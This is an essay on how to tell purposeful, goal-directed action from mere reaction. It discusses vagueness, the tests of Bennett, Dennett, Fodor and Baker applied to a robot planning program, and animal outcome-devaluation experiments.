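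We could add more categories by drawing more lines. Sainsbury objects that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." However many lines we draw, one group will contain the things to which the term applies beyond any doubt, and that group will have a sharp edge that matches nothing in the way people use the word. He makes the same objection to supervaluationists, who end up with an exact set of sentences that are true on every acceptable definition, and to degree theorists, who end up with an exact set of completely true sentences. In the example above, a program at depth 10 is completely an intentional agent and one at depth 9 is not. A degree theorist might answer that the numbers could be a good model of vagueness without being literally correct, just as polygons with more and more sides get closer to a circle though none of their sides is curved.

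Some philosophers doubt that the layers of vagueness go on forever. Michael Dummett imagined introducing the word "eminence" for things that are neither definitely hills nor definitely mountains, and pointed out that the line between hills and eminences would also be unclear. Wright, in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, agrees that the new word would not make things precise. But he thinks it is a misunderstanding to treat borderline cases as a third kind of thing, between the other two, that needs its own borders.

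Anscombe's reply doesn't depend on who is right about this, because it requires only that some cases are far from the line. However, people may disagree about whether a particular case is clear. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example that a car is clearly a vehicle, but people disagree about whether an elevator is one and are inconsistent in their own answers. We should expect the same with the program at depth 8.

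Some philosophers hold that certain mental properties can't have borderline cases. Their usual example is consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the creature in question. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be dim but is either on or off. He argues that every borderline case must have a description that shows competent speakers why it is borderline, as a man's height can show why he is borderline tall. He thinks no physical description could do this for consciousness, because we can conceive of a "zombie" that fits the description but has no experience. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, replies that there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems, or there are borderline cases. He rejects the first three, partly because the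 processes that scientists associate with consciousness, such as the sharing of information across the brain, come in degrees. We can't imagine what a borderline case is like, but he thinks this is an impossible demand, because a borderline case by definition isn't definitely like anything. This is a good answer to the objection that we can't imagine such cases, though it won't persuade people who doubt that consciousness is built from such processes. If Simon is right and only conscious beings can act for the sake of something, then some cases that look like borderline intentional agency are not borderline, but it isn't obvious that acting for the sake of an outcome requires experience.

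### Where Anscombe's reply stops

Anscombe was answering people who argue that there is no difference because there is no exact line. *Drawing the Line*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, calls this the line-drawing fallacy. Someone might deny that there are clear cases on both sides for a different reason, which is that people are stimulus-response systems too, with enormous tables that evolution and experience have filled in. She thinks everyone has misclassified the shopper who goes out for milk, and her argument doesn't rely on borderline cases, so Johnson's remark about twilight doesn't answer her. It also isn't enough to reply that people learn the term from examples like the shopper, because people once agreed on examples of witches even though there were no witches.

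A better answer is evidence that people use information about where their actions lead. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested a model similar to the program series. In the model, a person looks *k* steps ahead and relies on values stored from past rewards for everything after that. If *k* is 0, the person acts purely from habit, and if *k* is large enough, purely by planning. Thirty people played about 400 rounds of a game with three stages. In each round, the player chose one of two pictures. Each picture led to one of two second-stage positions 70% of the time and to the other 30%. The player then made another choice, which led in the same way to one of four final positions. Only one of these held a reward, which moved about every five rounds on average.

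Keramati and colleagues looked at what players did after different kinds of round. After a reward, a player acting purely from habit would repeat the first choice, even if the route had been a fluke. A player looking one step ahead would repeat it only if the first move had gone the usual way. A player planning all the way would repeat it if both moves had gone the usual way or both had gone the unusual way. The models that best fitted the first choices combined full planning with one-step planning and had no purely habitual part. Half the players had two seconds for each choice, and the other half, who had 0.7 seconds, relied more on one-step planning.

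This is good evidence that people do more than look up what has worked before. Habit still influenced the second choices, with a weight of 0.37 for players with more time and 0.59 for hurried ones. So a person can be at different points on the scale within a few seconds. Practice may also move people along it. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a model in which an agent's stored values become more accurate with experience, which gradually makes its searches shallower.

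The person who thinks we are all stimulus-response systems could reply that planning is only a chain of internal responses to stimuli. But if she uses the term that broadly, it covers the program at depth 20 as well as the table. There would still be a difference between a system that works out where its moves lead and one that doesn't, and we would need another name for it. Her claim would then be compatible with the shopper acting for the sake of getting milk.

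Even when everyone accepts the clear cases, Anscombe's reply also doesn't show that they differ in kind. Its comparison with day and night works even though they differ in how much light there is, which is a matter of degree. But vagueness doesn't show that a difference is only one of degree, either. Sainsbury points out that no existing plant is borderline between a strawberry and a raspberry, but that genetic engineers could probably produce a series of plants in between. It would be strange if their success turned the difference between today's strawberries and raspberries into a matter of degree. In the program series, the planners differ from one another in degree, while looking up a move and searching for one seem to be different kinds of process. The mixed programs between depths 0 and 1 don't settle whether they are.

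The reply doesn't show that a distinction matters, either. Some programs clearly have long names, some clearly have short ones, and some are borderline, but nobody needs to care about the difference. Anscombe had a separate argument for why it matters whether a killing is murder. Anyone who thinks it matters whether a program is an intentional agent also needs a separate argument, which will depend on what they want to use the classification for.

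Finally, the reply doesn't settle which side of the line a disputed case falls on, though it does rule out some ways of drawing the line. As LibreTexts notes, a definition on which it is night at one in the afternoon is wrong. But people may disagree about a case because they lack information, not because the term is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a snake's tail, which begins where the rib cage ends, even though the question of where it begins seems to have no answer. Similarly, investigators once had trouble deciding which of two identical twins had committed a murder, until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. If experts disagree about whether an insect acts for the sake of food, it would be premature to call the insect a borderline case before checking what it does when the food moves.

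### Two slippery slopes

People who say we can't stop at one place on the scale may have either of two arguments in mind. Jefferson's *Slippery Slope Arguments* surveys the versions that appear in ethics and law, and distinguishes the sorites version from an argument that two cases have no relevant difference. In *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, Govier also separates several types and holds that some need not contain any logical error.

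Philosophers widely agree that the sorites version of the argument is invalid. We don't have to classify the table and the planner at depth 20 alike just because there is no exact line between them. At most, the lack of an exact line makes some choices in the middle arbitrary. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but that is no reason to allow people to drive at 100.

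Bad reasoning of this sort can still change what people say. Jefferson describes an experiment in which Adam Corner and colleagues asked people whether a region had enough species of wild animals to deserve a special status for natural beauty. Some people said no and then learned that a region with a similar number had received the status, and a significant number of them changed their minds. In the same way, someone who gets used to calling one simple program an agent may start calling similar programs agents without any new reason to.

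The other argument relies on a shared justification rather than on small steps. John Keown argues that a doctor who agrees to a patient's request for euthanasia must already have judged that the patient would be better off dead. The same judgement, he says, would justify killing patients who are unable to ask. Pointing to clear cases of voluntary and non-voluntary euthanasia doesn't answer Keown, who knows they exist. His opponents have to explain why the patient's request matters even though the doctor makes the same judgement in both cases.

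Suppose I say that the program at depth 20 is an intentional agent because it gets the robot round the wall to the charger. You can point out that a suitable lookup table does that too, and ask me for a relevant difference. I could reply that the program changes its route when the charger moves and the table doesn't. This difference can be relevant without having a sharp boundary, just as bald people differ from others in how much hair they have, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald.

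It is harder to say what separates the shopper from a thermostat, or a dog from a bacterium that swims towards food. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took up this kind of challenge about paramecia, which are single-celled organisms. If nobody can name a relevant difference between two cases, we must classify them alike to be consistent, but consistency doesn't determine which classification to change. We could decide that the thermostat is an intentional agent, or that the shopper is not.

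## Philosophical tests for telling purpose from reaction

One difference between the shopper and the thermostat is how much a goal explains. The shopper might get milk by walking, driving, trying a second shop or phoning a neighbour, and "she wants milk" explains all these actions, which have little else in common, whereas the thermostat only operates one switch. Bennett (1983) developed this idea into a test in *Cognitive ethology*, a short reply to Daniel Dennett, who had encouraged biologists to explain animal behaviour by beliefs and desires. Bennett also hoped they would, but thought they needed a rule for when such an explanation is legitimate.

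### Bennett's test

Bennett starts from an idea of the philosopher Charles Taylor. Given where an animal is and what its body can do, it may be true that if it does A, it will soon get G. For example, a cat below a nest may soon eat if it climbs. We might then say that G is the animal's goal if it does whatever it physically can that would bring it G. A cat whose goal was eating would climb when climbing led to food and pounce when pouncing did.

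No real animal is like this. Bennett says he could arrange for any animal to get its food only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The animal won't do that, because it has no information about the arrangement. He therefore changes the rule to say that whenever the animal registers that doing A would bring it G, it does A. "Registering" is his word for having the information, in a sense broad enough for simple animals. He treats belief as one kind of registering, different from the others only in degree.

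Each of the animal's movements presumably has a physical cause as well, so we need a reason to mention a goal at all. Bennett argues that a goal explanation is legitimate when it covers a class of events that no single mechanical rule covers. If one stimulus-response rule covers the same events, we should prefer the rule, because its concepts are more basic and apply more widely. He adds that perhaps even two or three such rules should replace the goal explanation.

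Bennett's example is an animal that seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. Whenever a leopard threatens it, it does something that gets it away. Then someone discovers a smell, S, which a chemist could define without mentioning leopards, and a movement, R, which an anatomist could define by listing muscles. Every escape turns out to have been an R that followed an S. The rule "when it smells S, it does R" now explains everything that the goal explained, so we should stop saying that the animal is trying to escape. Bennett thinks it makes no difference whether the animal was born with this link or learned it.

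To test whether the simple rule fully explains the behavior, we have to vary both the sign of the leopard and the movement needed to escape. Suppose R is a sideways leap. We could let the animal hear a leopard that it can't smell, and let it smell one while it is in a narrow gully, where a sideways leap would only take it into a wall. If it ignores the growl and leaps into the wall, the simple rule was right. But it may respond to many different signs of leopards and escape by whatever means the place allows. Then the signs have in common only that they are evidence of leopards, and the movements only that they lead away from leopards, so we can't describe the pattern without mentioning the goal. Bennett would count both what the animal does on a first encounter and what it does after a few trials in which it could learn.

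Dennett worried that the best evidence of animal thought comes from one-off acts of cleverness, which scientists are trained to distrust as anecdotes. Bennett replied that thought can also show up as a regular pattern, in which an animal's behavior depends on its evidence about what results it will get, whereas a reflex links a smell to a muscle movement. Observers don't have to set up experiments to find such patterns, since they can wait for the conditions to vary naturally. Bennett thought the research of the time contained little convincing evidence of beliefs and desires in animals because researchers didn't know which regularities to look for.

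Bennett expects the concepts of belief and desire to "tail off" down the animal scale, applying strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and eventually giving way to weaker analogues. The reason, Bennett (1993) argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, is that a goal explanation is justified by grouping episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated, and it can do this to a greater or lesser degree. At one extreme is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. At the other is an animal that we can predict will go after a particular rabbit by some means or other. Bennett points out that some cases can still fall off the scale entirely, as the sea creature does, even if the animals in between are hard to place.

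The test gives sensible results for most of the program series. In an open room, four rules cover everything the depth-1 program does, beginning with "if the charger is to the east, go east." Bennett was unsure about cases with close to that many rules. No short list of rules covers the depth-20 program across rooms with different walls and chargers, because its moves have nothing in common except that each begins a route that ends nearer the charger.

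If we move the charger, the robot still goes to the old place, so the goal of reaching the charger doesn't sum up the 99 separate rules in its depth-0 table. The robot's goal could always have been that square rather than the charger. A new wall across the route rules this out, since the table will send the robot straight into the wall.

A giant table with a row for every arrangement of walls and chargers would pass, though. Bennett considers a similar case, an animal whose evolved, completely rigid links between stimuli and movements together make it good at getting food. He bets that no such animal exists, but he would let us explain its movements by its goal. Natural selection kept those links because they got food, so we have reason to expect that the ones we haven't seen yet get food too. He thinks an animal's ability to learn could give us the same assurance. On the definition used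 so far, the giant table is still a stimulus-response agent, because it uses no information about where its moves lead. So Bennett's test and that definition can give different results, but only for tables too big to build.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett first described what he called intentional systems in 1971. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, but the method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and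 what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Predicting behavior by attributing beliefs and desires works on people almost all the time. Dennett says it also works on other mammals, and we can use it to design better traps for them. It works on simpler things too. We can say that a clam won't open its shell until it is convinced that danger has passed, that a chess computer leaves a knight alone because it sees that it would lose a rook by taking it, and that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths.

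Dennett refuses to divide these descriptions into literal and figurative ones, although most people would. He thinks that trying to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they do would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary decision. In his view, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense.

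Dennett counts something as an intentional system only if treating it as having beliefs and desires gives us some predictive power that we didn't already have. This excludes a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

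Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as is worth considering. We might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on. But it has no concept of a boiler, and the same device, connected to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, we can say it believes that something is too much one way or the other.

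Suppose we improve the thermostat by giving it an eye that can spot people shivering and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. We also give it enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and we let it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to a different job without rebuilding it, and easier to say that its states are about heat and this room. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" at which such a series reaches a system that really represents the world around it. People are so much further along this series that we learn very little about how a person works from understanding a thermostat.

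This is a sorites series, so the lack of a sharp point at which beliefs begin doesn't show that the plain thermostat has them. Dennett includes the thermostat because the intentional stance predicts what it will do.

Bennett complains that Dennett has no theory of when the intentional stance is appropriate. Dennett had written that acts which training or habit can't explain "speak eloquently" of intelligence, but he didn't say why, or how training that needs no beliefs differs from learning that does. Bennett says that without a theory, the stance only expresses a liking for one way of talking, "a kind of dim poetry."

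Ten years later Bennett put the complaint more precisely. He asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation would be deeper. One answer is that we often don't know the chemistry, and another is that we are free to look at the animal however we like. Dennett sometimes gives the first answer and often sounds as though he is giving the second, which lets thermostats count as having thoughts and wants. Bennett thinks he should say that talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only when it unifies behaviour that has no single chemical explanation. We can say that a thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. Bennett agrees that the analogy is real, but one rule about 65 degrees covers everything the thermostat does, so the thoughts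 and wants add nothing to the explanation, and he says this has nothing to do with its being a machine.

Bennett seems right about the thermostat, and Dennett's lectern example supports him. Dennett says an engineer can fully understand a simple thermostat without crediting it with beliefs, so for the engineer the intentional stance adds no more than it does with the lectern. Dennett credits the thermostat with only slightly more than Bennett, who credits it with nothing.

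### Does it depend on who is looking?

If the engineer can predict the thermostat's behaviour without attributing beliefs to it and her neighbour can't, the thermostat may seem to have beliefs for the neighbour but not for the engineer. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended this objection to people. He imagined Martians intelligent enough to predict everything we do from the movements of our particles. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers, and it would seem to follow that we have no beliefs from their point of view.

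Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is objective. In one example, the Martians predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with countless other finger movements, or in different words, and the market would have responded the same way. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian, who both hear a Mrs Gardner take a phone call from her husband. He is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. This looks like magic to the Martian, who reaches the same prediction only after calculating the path of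 every vehicle on the way.

Dennett (1991) says in *Real Patterns* that a real pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, using a program that alternated ten black dots with ten white ones and then added random noise, more to some frames than to others. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, stating the rule and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits.

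We can try this on the robot in an open room ten squares by ten. Listing which of the four moves it makes from each of the 99 squares without the charger takes two bits a square, or 198 bits. The sentence "Take a shortest route to the charger, and go north or south before east or west." has 80 characters, or 640 bits at eight bits a character, so mentioning the goal saves nothing when the charger stays in one place. But a list that covers every position of the charger takes 19,800 bits, while the same sentence still describes all the moves. The goal becomes worth mentioning when the conditions vary, as Bennett would expect.

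Predicting a system's behaviour from its purposes can take far less calculation than predicting it from physical rules. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is either on or off. A square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square will be off. Someone could in principle arrange the squares into a computer that plays chess against itself. A self-reproducing pattern containing such a general-purpose computer would take about 10^13 squares. An observer could predict the computer's behaviour by applying the rule to trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of ticks. She could also work out White's best move in her head and look for the squares that represent it, though this is riskier because the chess program may play badly or stray debris on the grid may break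 the machine.

In this paper Dennett quotes Anscombe, who wrote that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would be absurd as a description of mental processes, and that it is interesting because it describes "an order which is there" whenever people act with intentions. He agrees that the order can be real even if nothing in the person's head has the same structure.

The reply still leaves the observer some role. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who have each formed an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behavior well, but they make different mistakes and may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there could be no further fact that makes one of them right about her beliefs, in which case the observer would choose between their accounts. The length of a description also depends partly on the language used,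 since the sentence about the charger is short only for someone who knows what a route is.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett is a realist and proposes the stricter condition that a short program must be able to carry out the interpretation. This would rule out using an enormous codebook to find a game of chess in random noise. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett to AI safety, recommends that people stop debating whether a system is an agent and instead debate how much sense it makes to consider it one, given what they know. This gives the observer a larger role than Dennett does, because what we know about a system can change while the patterns in its behaviour stay the same. Computer scientists have also turned the stance into formulas they can apply to programs.

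Dennett and Bennett agree that there may be no fact about exactly what a creature is after, but they differ over how to investigate it. A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at other small dark things. We could say that it is after flies and sometimes makes a mistake, or that it is after small dark things and never does. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, looks to what the behaviour evolved to do. He accepts that this doesn't settle the question completely, and denies that there must be an ultimate fact about it. Bennett suggests watching what else the animal does. Suppose it sometimes catches a bit of bark instead of a fly. If it also catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it is after flies, and it was wrong about the bark. If it has no other dealings with either, perhaps we shouldn't explain this behaviour by goals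 at all. Bennett's approach seems better than Dennett's, at least with animals that do enough different things, because it gives the observer something to look for before she concludes that there is no answer.

### Fodor's crumpled shirt

Jerry Fodor wanted a sharper distinction than either of them. He held that the mind works through internal representations. Critics objected that if he couldn't say which things have them, he had no reason to deny them to simple organisms, or even to paper clips. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes this as a long-standing objection. Fodor answered it in a 1986 paper, "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations".

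A simpler test would be whether something can respond differently to the same situation, but simple machines pass it too, as Campbell (1990) points out in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*. In his example, Fred sees a car run off the road at high speed and calls an ambulance, but on another day he might see the same thing and laugh. A cheap chess computer also gives different replies to the same move when it is set to different levels. We can explain this by some difference inside the computer, without supposing that it believes it should play better at one level.

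Fodor's own answer depends on which properties a creature can respond to. Some properties, such as an object's weight or the brightness of a light, enter into scientific laws. Fodor calls properties that don't "nonnomic", and his examples include being a left shoe and being a crumpled shirt. Laws apply to a crumpled shirt because of its weight and chemical composition, but not because it is a crumpled shirt, since there are too many ways for a shirt to be crumpled. Yet when Fred sees a crumpled shirt and irons it, he seems to do so because it is a crumpled shirt.

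Fodor thinks representation explains how this can happen. By ordinary laws, the way the shirt reflects light puts Fred into certain states, from which he infers that there is a crumpled shirt in front of him. A law may then connect his thinking that he sees a crumpled shirt with his reaching for the iron, even though no law connects the shirt itself with the ironing. On Fodor's account, a creature has representations if and only if it can respond selectively to nonnomic properties. He thinks it plausible that laws connect everything a thermostat or a light-seeking organism does with what it detects, so neither has representations, and the slide toward attributing them to paper clips stops well before that point.

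Campbell objects that we could always replace such explanations. In Fodor's own story, the properties of the light are enough to put Fred into the states that lead him to his conclusion and then to iron the shirt. We can explain each ironing by mentioning only properties that do enter into laws, and leave out that the thing was a crumpled shirt. Someone might reply that the light is different every time, and that being a crumpled shirt is what all the occasions have in common. Campbell answers that if Fred reliably irons things because they are crumpled shirts, then being a crumpled shirt does enter into a law, and Fodor was wrong to call it nonnomic. Fodor had expected an objection like this, and said that we do see shirts and that it is "loopy" to deny it. Campbell can accept that we see shirts, because he is asking whether being a crumpled shirt ever explains anything that the thing's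 other properties leave unexplained.

Campbell also argues that applying the test is circular. Whenever a creature responds to a crumpled shirt, it also responds to light. To decide which of these responses explains what it did, we would already have to know whether it represented the thing as a shirt, which is what the test was meant to determine. Silvers also finds Fodor's arguments inconclusive, because there are counterexamples to them.

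Campbell's first objection does more damage to Fodor than a similar one would do to Bennett. Bennett accepts that each episode, taken separately, has a mechanical explanation. He claims only that the goal picks out a reliable pattern that the mechanical explanations don't, and this claim doesn't depend on whether the pattern is called a law.

Even if Fodor could answer his critics, his test concerns perception more than purpose. Suppose someone trains an image classifier to ring a bell when its camera is pointed at a crumpled shirt. If this means that being a crumpled shirt enters into laws, then Fred's response to shirts no longer shows that he has representations. If it doesn't, the classifier has representations too, but it still merely reacts, because nothing in it depends on what ringing the bell will bring about. Fodor's test was meant to capture the requirement that an intentional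 agent be guided by how it takes things to be, but it leaves out acting for the sake of an outcome.

### Baker's argument that computers cannot act

Lynne Rudder Baker denies that machines can form intentions, on grounds unrelated to how varied their behaviour is. In *Machine Intentions*, Don Berkich sets out her 1981 argument as follows.

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
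3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to think and endorse a thought such as "I shall do A." Baker argues that no name or description can replace the "I" in that thought. Oedipus, for example, could demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he was the killer himself. For the third premise, she argues that a computer only transforms its input according to rules, and that no amount of third-person information about someone entails "that is me."

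Berkich attacks the second premise by replacing Castañeda's account of intention with Davidson's, though he doesn't claim that anyone knows how to program self-consciousness. On Davidson's account, which includes no thought about "I", someone acts with an intention if a suitable attitude and belief cause the action in the right way. The last condition rules out lucky accidents. Suppose Smith boards a plane marked "London" to get to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith's attitude and belief led him to board, and he got where he wanted to go, but only by accident.

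Baker could reply that the agent must at least believe that by doing this, *he himself* will get that. Berkich answers that the belief only has to be about the agent, and the agent doesn't have to think of itself as "I". The program at depth 20 keeps track of a position on its map that is in fact the robot's own, and this kind of self-representation doesn't seem to require self-consciousness. Berkich also says that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose seconds and probably his life. This argument is less convincing, because such a thought may not take any noticeable time.

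Animals are a better reason to reject the second premise, and Baker later came close to accepting this. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one, which infants and adult nonhuman animals also have. A dog that wants a bone and digs where it buried it is reasoning from its own point of view, although it has no concept of itself. Baker counts this as minimal agency. She also came to think that being an artefact is not in itself a deficiency. These changes leave room for machines that are minimal agents, though she didn't say that any exist.

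Berkich also replies that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. She seems to be thinking of something like a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disk. Machines can also gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, and run programs that evolved or that other programs wrote, so their information doesn't all come from a programmer. This is a good answer to people who think a machine can only carry out its designer's instructions, but a weaker one to Baker, because a learning machine still transforms its input according to rules, and she claimed that no such process produces a first-person perspective.

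Berkich's best example is a pair of Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, and they built maps, compared routes by their slopes and obstacles, and chose between them. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and admits that it would take further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and wants at all. The fact that mission control supplied the destination doesn't settle whether the rovers were agents or, as a sceptic will say, only extended the agency of their engineers. A courier also goes where the customer sends her, and she still acts for the sake of getting the parcel there.

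### Four verdicts on three cases

The table shows whether each philosopher would say the thing has the kind of goals, representations or intentions he or she wrote about. Some answers apply the philosophers' views to cases they didn't discuss.

| | Thermostat | Paramecium | Program at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Dennett | Yes, barely | Yes, barely | Yes |
| Fodor | No | No | Unclear |
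| Baker (1981) | No | No | No |

Bennett discusses thermostats but not paramecia. His tentacled sea creature resembles the usual picture of a paramecium, in which one stimulus sets off one movement, so his test would exclude paramecia unless experiments showed that they find food by many different signs and in many different ways. Dennett includes clams and thermostats, so he would hardly exclude a paramecium. Baker's argument was about computers, but a paramecium presumably can't think "I shall do A" either.

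It is unclear how Fodor's test classifies the program because of the circularity Campbell describes. The robot goes north because the square to the north is on a route to the charger, and being on a route to the charger, like being a crumpled shirt, is not part of physics. But the program receives the map as a pattern of electrical charges, and the circuits respond to those charges according to physical laws. To apply the test, we would have to know which description matters.

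Vagueness explains very little of the disagreement in the table. Baker's test is whether a thing is self-conscious, and her answer would be the same if every term in the argument were exact. The program at depth 20 is therefore a clear case only for people who accept that an agent can act for a purpose without being able to think about itself. Anscombe's remarks about cats and birds suggest that she would accept this for animals.

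Of the four tests, Bennett's most closely tracks the distinction between acting for an outcome and merely reacting. It also gives investigators an experiment to run, in which they change the signs and the available means and see whether the behaviour still leads to the same result. It can't settle much about a system that investigators have observed in only one situation. Another test keeps the signs and means the same and changes what the animal wants. Psychologists do this when they make a food unpleasant to a rat and see whether the rat keeps working for it.

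## Experiments that separate goal-directed action from habit in animals

A hungry rat soon learns to press a lever that delivers food. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat does it to get the food, and a habit if the sight of the lever merely triggers it, as bright light made Walter's tortoise swerve. In either case, the rat would seem to press in order to eat. A habit could form if each pellet that followed a press strengthened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it, without the rat learning what pressing does.

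In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for choosing between these explanations. The pressing is goal-directed only if it depends on a belief that pressing causes food to arrive and on a desire for the food. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion, but argues that they involve more theory than a definition of a goal needs.

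The belief and the desire must together make sense of the action. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes a later definition by Dickinson, in which information about what the action causes and information about the outcome's current value must interact "in a way that rationalizes the action". If hunger made a rat run in circles, the running would depend on wanting food, but it would not meet this definition unless the rat believed that running in circles would get it food.

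An experimenter can therefore change what the rat wants, or what pressing does, and see whether the rat presses less. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend such demanding tests by arguing that people too readily explain behaviour by thoughts and wants. Even a sunflower turning towards the light invites this kind of explanation, so Heyes and Dickinson want scientists to specify when it is unacceptable.

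### Making the food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson published the first outcome devaluation experiment of this kind in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the three-step procedure.

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenters give the rats pellets to eat and, separately from any lever pressing, injections of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. In one group the illness follows the pellets, and after several rounds these rats eat fewer of them. In the other group the pellets and the illness come at unrelated times.
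3. The rats get another chance to press the lever, but no pellets arrive.

In the third step, the rats that had become ill after eating pellets pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

The last step has to be done without food. If pellets arrived, a rat could press, taste something nasty and press less from then on, and that experience would weaken a habit too. Without pellets, the rat has never experienced a press followed by nasty food. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

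Balleine and colleagues' own experiment shows how much this precaution matters. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After one session in which the sequence earned sucrose solution, eight rats got the injection immediately and the other eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as much. When the sucrose returned in a later session, they soon cut back on both. If the experimenters had tested the rats only with sucrose, they might have concluded that both actions had depended on its value all along.

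In a second experiment, all the rats became ill after drinking the sucrose, and then half of them drank it again while the others drank water. In the test without sucrose, the rats that had drunk it again performed the first action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ in the second action. Earlier experiments with a single lever had given similar results. It seems that a rat learns that a food has become unpleasant only by eating it again after the illness and disliking it. Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning.

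The action closest to the reward may depend on Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one thing signals another, rather than on knowledge of what the action causes. If a lever signals sucrose, a rat may find the lever less attractive when it finds sucrose less attractive, whatever it knows about the effects of pressing the lever. This complicates the original devaluation test, because an animal may respond less after the reward is devalued without having any belief about what its action causes.

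A stricter version of the test uses two levers, one for food pellets and one for sucrose. Before the test, the rats eat their fill of one of the foods. Healthy rats then press less on the lever that used to deliver that food, but not on the other. A general loss of appetite would affect both levers, so the rats must have some information about which lever goes with which food. That information could still be about the levers themselves rather than about what pressing them does.

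A rat can also fail a devaluation test for reasons other than habit. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who trains hungry rats to work for a sugar solution and then makes them thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much they want it. Their behaviour changes only if they have previously consumed the solution while thirsty. Someone who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal. Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment settles whether an action is goal-directed. An animal that doesn't change its behaviour may be acting from habit, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing.

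### Breaking the link between action and food

To test the belief criterion, experimenters leave the food as it is and change what the action does. For example, they may switch a rat that has learned to press a lever for food to an omission schedule, in which food arrives only if the rat doesn't press. According to *The three principles of action*, a rat that presses in order to get food should stop, while a rat that presses from habit should carry on.

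Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that failed this test. The pigeon had started to approach and peck at a small light that regularly came on before food. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial when it pecked. At first it pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the light no longer signalled food and the pecking died out. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and it went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

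The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal on such a schedule may still believe that its action works. Chicks that got food only when they did not approach a bowl still obtained it about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't explain why the pigeon repeatedly stopped and resumed pecking. If it pecked because it believed pecking produced food, then food that arrived without pecking should have made it peck less, but such food started it pecking again.

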